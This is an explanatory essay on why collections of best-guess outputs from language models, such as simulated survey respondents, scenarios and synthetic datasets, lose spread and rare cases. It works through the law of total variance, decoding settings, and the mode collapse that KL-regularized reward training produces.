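# When individually sensible AI predictions add up to an implausible world

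## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to assign probabilities to what comes next in a passage. Most people use these models to answer one question at a time. Pollsters, companies and researchers also use them to produce many answers at once, then treat the collection as a stand-in for something in the world, such as the adults of a country, a range of possible futures or a set of records. Largely for arithmetic reasons, such a collection can represent the world poorly even when each answer is the most reasonable one available.

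Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether they own a car. Each of the 700 who live in the suburbs has a 70% chance of saying yes, and each of the 300 who live in the city centre has a 60% chance. The best guess for any one person is yes, because yes is the likelier answer for everyone. Together, these guesses predict that all 1,000 people own a car, yet the same probabilities imply about 670 yes answers (490 from the suburbs and 180 from the centre) and about 330 noes. If the answers are independent, the number of yes answers will almost always fall between 620 and 720, and the chance that everybody says yes is roughly 1 in 10<sup>175</sup>. The unanimous list is still the most probable single list of 1,000 answers, but so many lists contain about 330 noes that one of them is practically certain to occur.

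A person either owns a car or does not, so a "70% chance of saying yes" to a question about owning one reflects what the guesser knows, which is that 70 in 100 people who fit the same description own a car. Opinions add a second kind of chance, because the same person may answer differently on another day. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) recounts how survey methodology has long worked with this idea. In a 1992 model by Zaller and Feldman, for example, an answer is an average over the considerations a respondent happens to sample at that moment. Simulated respondents are language models that answer a survey or experiment in the role of a described person (a persona). Evaluations of them adopt the same idea by treating each simulated respondent as one draw from the people who match the persona, so many such draws together should approximate the population.

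### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 as the first token, and a full stop has a probability of 0.9 after it, the answer "Yes." has a probability of 0.63.

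People can also word the same answer in several ways, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it (Wagner and Abend, 2025, *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*). Suppose a model gives "No." a probability of 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.7 evenly among four ways of saying yes. The most likely string is then "No.", at 0.3 against 0.175 for each of the others, although yes is a much more likely answer than no.

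The modal answer, or argmax, is the answer to which a model gives the highest probability, in this case yes. Sampling means drawing an answer at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into a piece for each candidate token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. The dart hits the longest piece most often, but it hits the others too. A program that always takes the modal token does not sample. Aboulalaâ argues that the purpose of sampling is to write each continuation as often as it is correct, not to add variety. On this account, if a continuation is correct in 45% of similar contexts, a model should write it 45% of the time, and writing it every time over-represents it.

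Because a language model draws each token at random according to its probability, a long text seldom contains the most probable token at every step. If that token has a probability of 0.45 each time, the model draws it seven times in a row in only about 1 case in 270.

Temperature is a setting that changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one again. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the large pieces grow and the small ones shrink, until near zero only the modal token is left; above 1 the pieces become more equal. For the 1,000 people, with an answer one token long, the effect is easy to work out:

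| How the program picks the answer | Chance of yes, suburbs | Chance of yes, centre | Expected yes answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 84% | 69% | 799 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 70% | 60% | 670 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 60% | 55% | 588 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature for developers to 1, and several frontier models now reject any other value, according to Aboulalaâ. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores a temperature that the user supplies, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

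A model's probabilities, such as the 70% above, depend on how its developers trained it, usually in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model until its probabilities match, as closely as possible, how often each continuation follows in the training text. The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. If the training text contained many honest descriptions of people in the suburbs, and 70% of those people had a car, a good base model would continue a new description of that kind with a car about 70% of the time. Text doesn't always reflect the world this accurately, because writers leave out what they take to be obvious. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

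Post-training, the later phase, turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on chosen examples of helpful responses, and often also with a reward that reflects which responses people prefer. The goal changes from matching frequencies to giving good answers. Wagner and Abend point out that, in the simplest setting, a model earns the highest reward by placing all its probability on the best response. In practice, developers add a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained probabilities, which limits this tendency. But if they reward correct guesses about who owns a car, training still pushes the model towards answering yes for all 1,000 people.

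### Terms for the spread of a population

A distribution lists the possible answers and how often each occurs. One common measure of its spread is the variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, 670 yes answers give a mean of 0.67 and a variance of about 0.22. In the unanimous population, every answer equals the mean, so the variance is zero. Under-dispersion means that a set of outputs has less spread than what it represents, and over-dispersion means that it has more. The example is over-dispersed at a temperature of 2, where it gives 588 yes answers and 412 noes, a more even split than in the real town, with a variance of 0.24.

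Variance is a poor guide to rare cases. Suppose the same 1,000 people report how far they drove last year. Most drove less than 20,000 kilometres, but twenty, some of them taxi drivers or travelling salespeople, drove more than 60,000. Those twenty are in the tail, the rare and extreme part of the distribution. If the descriptions don't distinguish them from the others, each person has a 2% chance of being one of them, and the best guess for each is an ordinary distance. A population built from best guesses would therefore contain no heavy drivers. This error may be tolerable for estimating average fuel use, but it would make the population useless for studying heavy drivers.

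Suppose a second question asks whether the person drives their own car to work, and everyone has a 40% chance of saying yes. The marginal distribution is how the answers to one question are spread over the population. Here it is 670 yes and 330 no for owning a car, and 400 yes and 600 no for driving it to work. The joint distribution is how often each combination of answers occurs in the same person. In this example, all 400 drivers must be among the 670 owners. A program that draws the two answers separately, each with the correct probability, will get both marginal distributions right on average. But it will get the joint distribution wrong, because it will produce about 132 people who drive their own car to work and do not own one.

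A language model can in principle avoid this if both questions are in the same text, because its probabilities for the second answer then depend on the first. Aboulalaâ notes that sampling one token at a time in this way, at a temperature of 1 and without discarding unlikely tokens, gives an exact sample from the model's joint distribution. That distribution may still differ from the town's.

### Predicting a case and representing a whole

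The modal answer is still the right one for some tasks. Wagner and Abend use the example of a coin that lands on heads more often than tails. Saying heads every time is the most accurate way to predict unseen tosses, but describing the coin requires reporting how often each side comes up. They call the first task response prediction and the second distribution estimation, and an ideal model would give different probabilities for each.

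The same holds for the 1,000 people. Guessing yes for everyone gets about 670 answers right. Sampling an answer for each person gets only about 562 right, because the sampled noes often go to people whose real answer is yes. The modal answer is therefore the better choice for a question about one person, at least where the model's probabilities are sound, which can't be taken for granted. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping found that a model's likelier answers are often correct, but that this depends on the task, the model and the method for turning probabilities into text.

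For a question about the population, such as how many people own no car, sampling is the better method. It makes about 108 fewer correct guesses but produces roughly the right number of people without a car. It does not matter that they are the wrong individuals, as long as nobody uses the output to describe a particular person.

Statisticians met this problem well before language models, when they had to fill gaps in incomplete datasets. *Predicting missing values. A good idea?* (van Buuren, 2026) compares two ways of filling them. "Predict" uses the expected value given everything else in the record, and "draw" adds random noise to that value, of about the size of the model's usual error. In a simulation where half the values were missing at random and the other variables explained little of the outcome, the draws had twice the squared error of the predictions (0.80 against 0.40), but they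 better preserved the share of high values. 10% of the true values lay above a high cut-off, compared with 10.1% after filling the gaps with draws and only 5.4% with predictions. In the textbook section "Imputation is not prediction", van Buuren warns that the method with the lowest error per case is a bad one for completing a dataset.

The numbers in van Buuren's simulation are averages of continuous quantities, not modal answers to yes-or-no questions, but the user faces the same choice.

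Sampling can also fail, particularly for long outputs. A forum post, *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, describes a hypothetical language model with one extra token that never occurs in real text. The model gives this token a 1% probability at each step until it appears, and 100% afterward. On real text, the model predicts almost as well as it would without the extra token. But when it generates 500 tokens, the extra token is almost certain to appear, and the model then repeats it until the end. The example is artificial, but it shows that a model can predict each next token of real text well and still generate implausible text when it has to continue from its own output.

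People now ask language models for three kinds of whole, of which simulated populations attract the most commercial interest. Pollsters, market researchers, political campaigns and social scientists use them because fewer people respond to surveys and interviewing has become much more expensive, while a model can answer immediately and at any scale. Pew Research Center describes the practice, sometimes called "silicon sampling", as asking AI what the public thinks instead of asking people. The polling company Gallup is testing a version with the startup Simile. Each simulated respondent is based on an in-depth interview with one of about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel, and together their answers are meant to approximate those of a random sample, according to Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*. Gallup does not intend to publish population estimates from it,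 and sees more promise in testing questionnaires and modelling groups that are hard to reach. Simile's commercial panels range from hundreds of thousands to millions of simulated people, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026).

Scenarios are accounts of how events might unfold. Researchers and planners want them to explore possible futures or to test a large policy change before it takes effect. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists both uses among the attractions of simulation. For scenarios, the whole is both the set of futures and the course of events within each one.

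Synthetic datasets are collections of records, conversations or other examples generated by a model. AI developers use them for training because collecting as many examples from people would be slow and costly. Each record may look ordinary on its own, but the developer also needs to know whether the dataset contains too few unusual ones.

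## Why best guesses lose spread and extremes

A best guess draws only on what the guesser knows about a case, so a set of best guesses leaves out variation that comes from anything else. The law of total variance, a standard identity in statistics, gives the amount of variation lost.

### How much spread an average keeps

Let *Y* be the quantity of interest, such as a person's answer, and let *X* be everything the guesser knows about that person. The conditional mean, E[*Y* | *X*], is the average of *Y* among all cases with the same *X*. It is the best guess if the aim is to make the average squared error as small as possible. Each case then has two parts, *Y* = E[*Y* | *X*] + *e*, where *e* is what the guess misses. Among cases with the same *X*, the positive and negative values of *e* cancel, so *e* averages zero whatever *X* is. This makes *e* uncorrelated with the conditional mean, and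 the variances of uncorrelated parts add up:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

The first term on the right is the variance between cases that look different to the guesser, and the second is the average variance among cases that look the same. A list of conditional means includes only the first, so it has too little spread unless *X* completely determines *Y*.

Suppose 600 people fit one description and each have a 70% chance of answering yes to some question, while 400 people fit another and each have a 40% chance. The expected number of yes answers is 420 + 160 = 580. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the overall mean is 0.58. The variance between the groups is 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18², or about 0.022, and the average variance within them is 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.24, or 0.222, for a total of about 0.244. A list that gives 0.7 for each of the 600 and 0.4 for each of the 400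 therefore has the right total number of yes answers but only about 9% of the right variance. More detailed descriptions would capture more of the variance, but only as far as the added details predict the answer.

*Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2025) points out that the same identity holds for several quantities at once, with covariances in place of variances. Its simplest example is a single quantity with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, measured with an error that also has a variance of 1. The measurements have a variance of 2. The best estimate of each true value is half the measurement, so the estimates have a variance of only ½.

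The proportion of extreme values falls by far more than the variance does. In this example, about 1 in 44 true values is greater than 2, but only about 1 in 430 estimates is. For values greater than 3, the proportions are 1 in 740 true values and roughly 1 in 90,000 estimates.

### What the modal answer does to groups

A simulated respondent has to answer yes or no and can't answer 0.7. The best guess is then the more likely answer, and its effect on the spread is less predictable.

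For the 1,000 people above, the modal answers are 600 yeses and 400 noes. The total is close to the expected 580, and the variance of 0.240 is close to the true 0.244, so a check on either figure would find little wrong. But every yes now comes from the first group and every no from the second. Group membership explains 100% of the variance, when it should explain about 9%, and the gap between the groups has grown from 30 percentage points to 100. If the two groups were supporters of rival parties, the simulated survey would show complete polarisation.

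In the town with the cars, the modal answers instead erased the difference between the suburbs and the centre, because yes was the more likely answer in both. For a yes-or-no question, modal answers make two groups look like opposites if their yes shares fall on either side of 50%, even at 51% and 49%. They make the groups look identical if both shares are on the same side, even at 95% and 55%. Sampling at a temperature below 1, or from a model whose probabilities post-training has sharpened, moves each share part of the way toward 0% or 100%.

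Best guesses can also leave out an answer that is neither rare nor extreme. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017), a paper on restoring damaged images, describes a quantity that is always −1, 0 or 1 and that the guesser sees only through noise. If −1 and 1 are each more than about 1.65 times as likely as 0, a guesser who picks the most likely value given the noisy observation never picks 0. With chances of 40%, 20% and 40%, for example, the guesses never include 0, even though it is the true value a fifth of the time. Guessing the conditional mean doesn't solve the problem, because that mean can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, mostly on values that the quantity never takes.

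Blau and Michaeli show the same two failures with noisy pictures of handwritten digits, to which they added blank pictures that made up about 9% of the total. The conditional mean averages all the digits that could have produced the noisy picture, which gives a blur. As the noise grows, the modal reconstruction is more often blank. The blank pictures are all identical, while each handwritten digit is a little different, so the blank is by far the most common single picture even though most pictures contain a digit.

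### Events that never happen

Suppose a planner lists 500 independent events, each with a 2% chance of occurring next year. The best guess for each event is that it won't happen. On average, these guesses are right for 490 of the 500 events, and no other list of predictions does better. But a scenario built from all 500 guesses describes a year in which none of the events occurs, and the chance of that is 0.98<sup>500</sup>, or about 1 in 24,000. The average would be ten events, and most years would bring between 4 and 16, although nobody could say in advance which ones.

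This result depends on the events being independent. If a single cause triggered all 500 together, the expected number would still be ten, but there would be a 98% chance of a year with none, so the quiet scenario would be reasonable. To judge how implausible it is that none of the events happen, a planner therefore needs to know how they are linked as well as how likely each one is.

### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

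Like the unanimous list of car owners, the quiet year is still the most probable single outcome. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with a coin that lands on heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a chance of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly ten tails is 13%. The chance of getting between 5 and 15 tails is about 94%.

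Information theory has a name for the sequences that actually turn up. The surprise of an outcome *x* is −log P(*x*), which is large when the outcome is improbable, and the entropy H is the average surprise. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, a doctoral thesis, defines the typical set as all outcomes whose surprise is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

| −log P(*x*) − H | < ε

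With logarithms to base 2, surprise is measured in bits. The 100 tosses have an entropy of 46.9 bits. A sequence of 100 heads has a surprise of only 15.2 bits, and each head replaced by a tail adds 3.17 bits, so a sequence with ten tails has a surprise equal to the entropy. With a margin of 16 bits, the typical set consists of all sequences with 5 to 15 tails, which excludes 100 heads. This set holds 94% of the probability but contains less than a trillionth of the possible sequences. The more common definition divides by the length of the sequence, which makes sequences of different lengths easier to compare.

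An untypical result can still be a good one. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a collection of well-written 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake. Sampled stories would contain ten mistakes on average, while the most probable story contains none. The most probable story is the better choice for someone who wants one clean story, but it doesn't show how often people misspell words.

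### Empty translations

In 2019, machine translation researchers found a case in which the most probable outputs were untypical, using models far smaller than today's. Translation programs then used beam search to look for the most probable translation. Beam search builds a sentence token by token and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial sentences at each step. It can miss the most probable full sentence, so nobody knew exactly which translations the models ranked highest.

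In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) made it feasible to search exactly for a model's most probable translation. Adding a token to a translation can only lower its probability, so their program could safely drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They tested it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. For 51.8% of them, the model assigned an empty translation a higher probability than any other. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, this happened almost every time.

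The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Beam search, which kept ten partial sentences at each step, scored 30.3, but its good results depended on missing the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model had a serious flaw.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame much of the problem on searching for the mode. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew translations at random from each model. In most cases, these samples resembled human translations in length, word choice and word order, while beam-search translations differed more and were usually shorter. For 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the languages and the test set, at least one of 1,000 samples was empty. Those sentences had only 1.2 empty samples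 on average. An output with a chance of about 1 in 1,000 can still be the mode if the model spreads the rest of the probability over enough alternatives.

However, single samples made worse translations. They averaged 22.4 on the test sets on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, while beam search averaged 28.6. Eikema and Aziz reached 28.8 by drawing 30 samples for each sentence and choosing the one most similar to the rest.

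Later work by Yoshida and colleagues supports them on the main point by showing that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless mode. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a small share of the training examples contains one of ten bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the mode as long as the bad share is below one third. A scientific paper might have 2<sup>100</sup> equally good abstracts, in which case a bad share of about 1 in 10<sup>29</sup> is enough to make a bad output the mode, even though sampling would almost never produce it.

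The trouble should therefore be greatest where many answers are acceptable, and experiments support this. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with the correction of grammatical errors, where far fewer answers are acceptable. For grammar, the models gave the best answer a probability of 40% on average, and searching more thoroughly for the mode did not worsen the results. Yoshida and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, on 1,000 prompts and found that the mode was empty for 70.7% of them. Most of the prompts with a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. In two versions of the model that others had trained further on complete responses, the mode was empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts.

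Eikema and Aziz seem to go too far when they also argue that a mode with so little probability is essentially arbitrary. When Yoshida and colleagues searched a translation model for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a full sentence.

### What sampling costs

If yes has a 70% chance, an answer drawn at random with those odds is right 58% of the time, because the draw and the truth are both yes in 49% of cases and both no in 9%. Always choosing yes is right 70% of the time. In general, if the more likely of two answers has probability *p*, choosing it is right with probability *p*, and a draw is right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The difference is greatest at *p* = 75%, where it is 12.5 percentage points, and disappears at 50% and 100%. Drawing at random produces 2*p* times as many errors as choosing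 the more likely answer, so it nearly doubles them when that answer is almost certain.

For quantities, a random draw from the conditional distribution has exactly twice the expected squared error of the conditional mean. The draw and the true value vary independently around that mean with equal variance, and the expected squared difference between them is the sum of the two variances. Predicting the mean leaves only the variance of the true value. This is why the draws in van Buuren's simulation had twice the error of the predictions. Blau and Michaeli prove that matching the overall distribution never requires more than doubling the squared error.

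Freirich and colleagues, in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021), show that other estimates can match the distribution as well as random draws do, with a smaller error. The difference is often large. In the example with normal measurements, the best estimates have a squared error of 0.5 and random draws have 1.0. Multiplying every best estimate by √2 restores the variance to 1 and raises the error only to 0.59.

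Such savings depend on how much of the whole has to be right, as the 600 and 400 people show:

| Method | Yes, group of 600 | Yes, group of 400 | Total yes | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answers | 600 | 0 | 600 | 660 |
| Modal answers, with 20 yeses changed to no | 580 | 0 | 580 | 652 |
| Random draws (expected numbers) | 420 | 160 | 580 | 556 |

Changing 20 answers fixes the total and loses only eight correct answers. The marginal distribution is then right, but the joint distribution of group and answer is as wrong as before, with 97% of the first group and nobody in the second saying yes. Getting the groups right requires 420 yeses in the first group and 160 in the second. If we know nothing about individual members, it doesn't matter who gets them, and the expected number of correct answers falls to 556. Someone who wants to compare groups therefore has to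 accept many more individual errors than someone who needs only the total.

### Why one list cannot be best for both

Under squared error, the conditional mean is the only guess with the smallest possible expected error. By the law of total variance, a list of conditional means lacks the variance within groups, so any list with the full variance must include some guesses with larger expected error.

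Blau and Michaeli show that a different measure of error would not remove the conflict. They prove that, if the available information leaves the answer uncertain, minimising the error in each case cannot be relied on to reproduce the true distribution, whichever measure is used. It can work in particular settings. For example, if −1 and 1 are equally likely and 0 never occurs, choosing the most likely value in each case gives the right distribution, but some small changes to the setting break the match.

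They also prove that a small loss of accuracy can greatly improve the distribution of a list of best guesses, as multiplying by √2 did. As the distribution gets closer to a perfect match, each further improvement requires a larger loss of accuracy. When they compared 16 programs for enlarging images, none had both the lowest error and the most natural-looking results.

For some purposes, users can avoid the choice by keeping the probabilities themselves. For example, they can compute the expected 580 yeses from the 70% and 40% figures without producing any individual answers. They still have to choose when they need actual people, events or records, for instance to feed into another program.

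### How statisticians dealt with the problem

The astronomer Arthur Eddington was already complaining about lost spread by 1940. He had supplied a formula for correcting noisy measurements of parallax, the small apparent shift used to work out a star's distance. Astronomers were treating the distribution of the corrected values as an improved picture of the true distribution, which Eddington called fallacious. Jaffe and colleagues quote his explanation that the corrected values err as far towards too little spread as the raw ones err towards too much. In their example, the variance is 1 for the true values, 2 for the measurements and ½ for the corrected values.

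Louis proposed a remedy in 1984, now called constrained Bayes estimation, and Ghosh developed it in *Constrained Bayes Estimation With Applications* (1992). It was meant to produce estimates whose histogram resembles that of the true values, which helps, for example, to identify which subgroups of a population lie above a cut-off. The method minimises squared error among all estimates that have the right mean and standard deviation. For a single quantity, this means multiplying each best estimate's distance from the overall mean by the true standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the best estimates. The factor of √2 above is an example. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the resulting squared error is at most twice that of the best estimates.

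The correction matters most for summaries other than the mean. Frey and Cressie (2003), in *Some results on constrained Bayes estimators*, note that the usual best estimates typically give biased results for nonlinear summaries, such as the share of districts above a threshold. Jaffe and colleagues give the example of a company that sent a promotional email to some of its customers. The best estimates suggested that the email increased website visits in almost every customer segment, but a separate estimate of the distribution of effects indicated that it reduced visits in a sizeable fraction of segments. Stretching the best estimates to the right variance was enough to remove the false impression that the email helped almost everywhere.

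In 1998, Shen and Louis proposed "triple-goal" estimates, which are meant to give a good distribution, good ranks and good individual values at once. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes three steps. The statistician estimates the distribution of the true values, estimates each unit's rank, and then gives each unit the value that matches its rank in that distribution. With 100 hospitals, the lowest-ranked one receives the value at the 0.5th percentile, the next receives the value at the 1.5th, and so on up to the 99.5th. The estimates do well on all three goals, though they are not the best possible for any of them. They also depend heavily on the assumed model. In simulations for *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009), they did somewhat better than a simpler method when the assumptions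 were correct, but were not robust to wrong assumptions.

Other fields also use random draws, as van Buuren does for missing values. Geologists who map the grade of an ore from a few boreholes can use kriging, which gives the best linear estimate at each point in between but produces a map smoother than the real ground. Conditional simulation draws many possible maps at random. Each map matches the borehole measurements and varies between the boreholes about as much as the real ground does. The kriged map is better for estimating the grade at a particular spot, while the simulated maps are better for estimating how often rich pockets occur.

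A related error arises when people sort cases with a program and count the results, a practice known as "classify and count". Suppose a program recognises 90% of the complaints among a company's messages and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. If 200 of 10,000 messages are complaints, the program flags 180 of them along with 490 ordinary messages. The count is 670, more than three times the true number, even though the program is right about 95% of the messages. Treating every message as ordinary would be right for 98% of them but would give a count of zero. An analyst who knows the program's two rates can correct the count by subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from the 6.7% of messages flagged and dividing by 85%, the difference between the 90% and 5% rates. This gives the true 2%. The correction works only if both rates are the same for the new messages as for those on which the analyst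 measured them.

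## How decoding and training concentrate a model's answers

In the town with the cars, someone chose the most likely answer for every resident. Few users of language models do this on purpose, but a similar loss can occur during post-training, which changes a model's probabilities, and during decoding, which then turns those probabilities into text. Decoding is simpler, and much of its arithmetic also applies to training.

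### Rules for choosing tokens

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so every run on the same prompt gives essentially the same text. Simulating 1,000 respondents with one persona therefore produces essentially the same answer 1,000 times.

Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "I", it is equally likely to finish with "do", "don't" or "might", while "No" always ends the reply. Greedy decoding starts with "I" and produces a reply with probability 0.2, half that of "No". Beam search would find "No" because it keeps more than one partial reply at each step, but it still returns the same reply on every run, so it doesn't reproduce the spread of the model's answers.

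Low temperature keeps some randomness but makes unlikely answers rarer. Suppose a question has three possible answers, each one token long, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. In 1,000 draws, the third answer appears about 22 times instead of 100. The rarer an answer is, the larger the share of its probability it loses. If one answer has a 1% chance and a single alternative has the other 99%, the same setting reduces the 1% to about 1 in 9,800.

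Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. A newer rule, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. Truncation can make a rare answer impossible, whereas low temperature only makes it rarer.

| Rule | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
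|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Top-k with *k* = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p with *p* = 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 |

The last row combines two settings that look mild. The temperature raises the combined probability of the first two answers to 0.96. That is above the cut-off, so top-p removes an answer that one person in ten would give.

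Truncation makes sense for long texts because a small chance of a bad token at each step adds up, as it did with the extra token in the forum post. That reason is much weaker for a survey answer of one or two tokens.

Decoding can't be the whole explanation. The large providers now set the default temperature to 1, yet *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when a user asks for a random city. At a temperature of 1 and without truncation, such repetition has to come from the model's probabilities.

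### The optimum of reward training

Let r(*y*) be the reward for an answer *y*, and let π<sub>ref</sub> be the reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. If developers penalise straying from π<sub>ref</sub>, the new model, π, should maximise its average reward minus the penalty:

E<sub>π</sub>[r(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) over answers drawn from the new model. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as they differ more. β sets the weight of the penalty.

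*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible π. Adding a little probability to an answer changes the objective at a rate of r(*y*) − β(log(π(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) + 1). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the result. Solving for π gives

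π\*(*y*) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) · exp(r(*y*)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the first probability by e², or about 7.4, and leaves the other two unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. The second answer is still three times as likely as the third, whereas a temperature of 0.5 would have made it nine times as likely. If β were 0.1, the second and third answers would have a combined probability of about 1 in 33,000.

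In the town car-ownership example, suppose the reference model has exactly the right probabilities (70% in the suburbs and 60% in the centre), and developers give a reward of 1 for each correct guess. In the suburbs, answering yes gets an average reward of 0.7 and answering no gets 0.3. With β at 0.1, the optimally trained model answers yes for 99% of people in the suburbs and 92% in the centre, so it predicts about 970 car owners instead of 670. The error arises even though the training data contained no mistakes and the training optimised exactly the reward the developers chose.

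GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They compare any two answers *a* and *b* at the optimum:

π\*(*a*)/π\*(*b*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*b*) · exp((r(*a*) − r(*b*))/β)

Because the reward gap is in the exponent, small gaps have enormous effects. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, if the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the answer with the higher reward becomes more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other.

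If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A correct solution that the reference model writes once for every 99 times it writes another will therefore remain rare, even if the penalty is weakened. A rare answer can become more likely than a common one only if it has a higher reward. In one of the paper's examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 starts out about 6.7 times as likely as an answer with a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β is about 0.13, and a smaller β makes the higher-reward answer more likely.

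GX-Chen and colleagues show that the spread of a model's answers depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, whichever direction of the KL penalty is used. Reversing the direction does change the formula for the optimum. Many researchers had blamed the direction for the concentration of answers. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and a common intuition is that averaging over the new model's answers favours concentration, while averaging over the reference model's answers favours spread.

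Their argument assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but real training may not. They also count an outcome as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. That standard suits a search for new drug molecules or different proofs, but a pollster wants common opinions to stay common and rare ones to stay rare. The result for equal rewards is reassuring for the pollster, because training that rewards every opinion equally leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged.

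Other researchers draw a different conclusion from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10<sup>−43</sup> will practically never turn up in a sample. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising the average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley had similarly observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that maximising reward without a penalty makes the distribution collapse. Some recent training omits the penalty, and RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes,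 and Why SFT Forgets* cautions that the result about the optimum doesn't apply there.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The rewards often come from people who compare or rate responses, and their taste can narrow the answers further. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias: raters prefer familiar, predictable text even when an unusual response is just as good. They connect it to older findings in psychology, for instance that people come to like what they have met before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. Leaving out a noise term, their model of the reward is

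r(*y*) = r<sub>true</sub>(*y*) + α log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)

Here r<sub>true</sub> is the real quality of the response, a base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, and α measures how much familiarity counts.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The study formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then computed each response's per-token probability under two base models. If familiarity made no difference to the helpfulness ratings, α would be close to zero. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each ±0.07.

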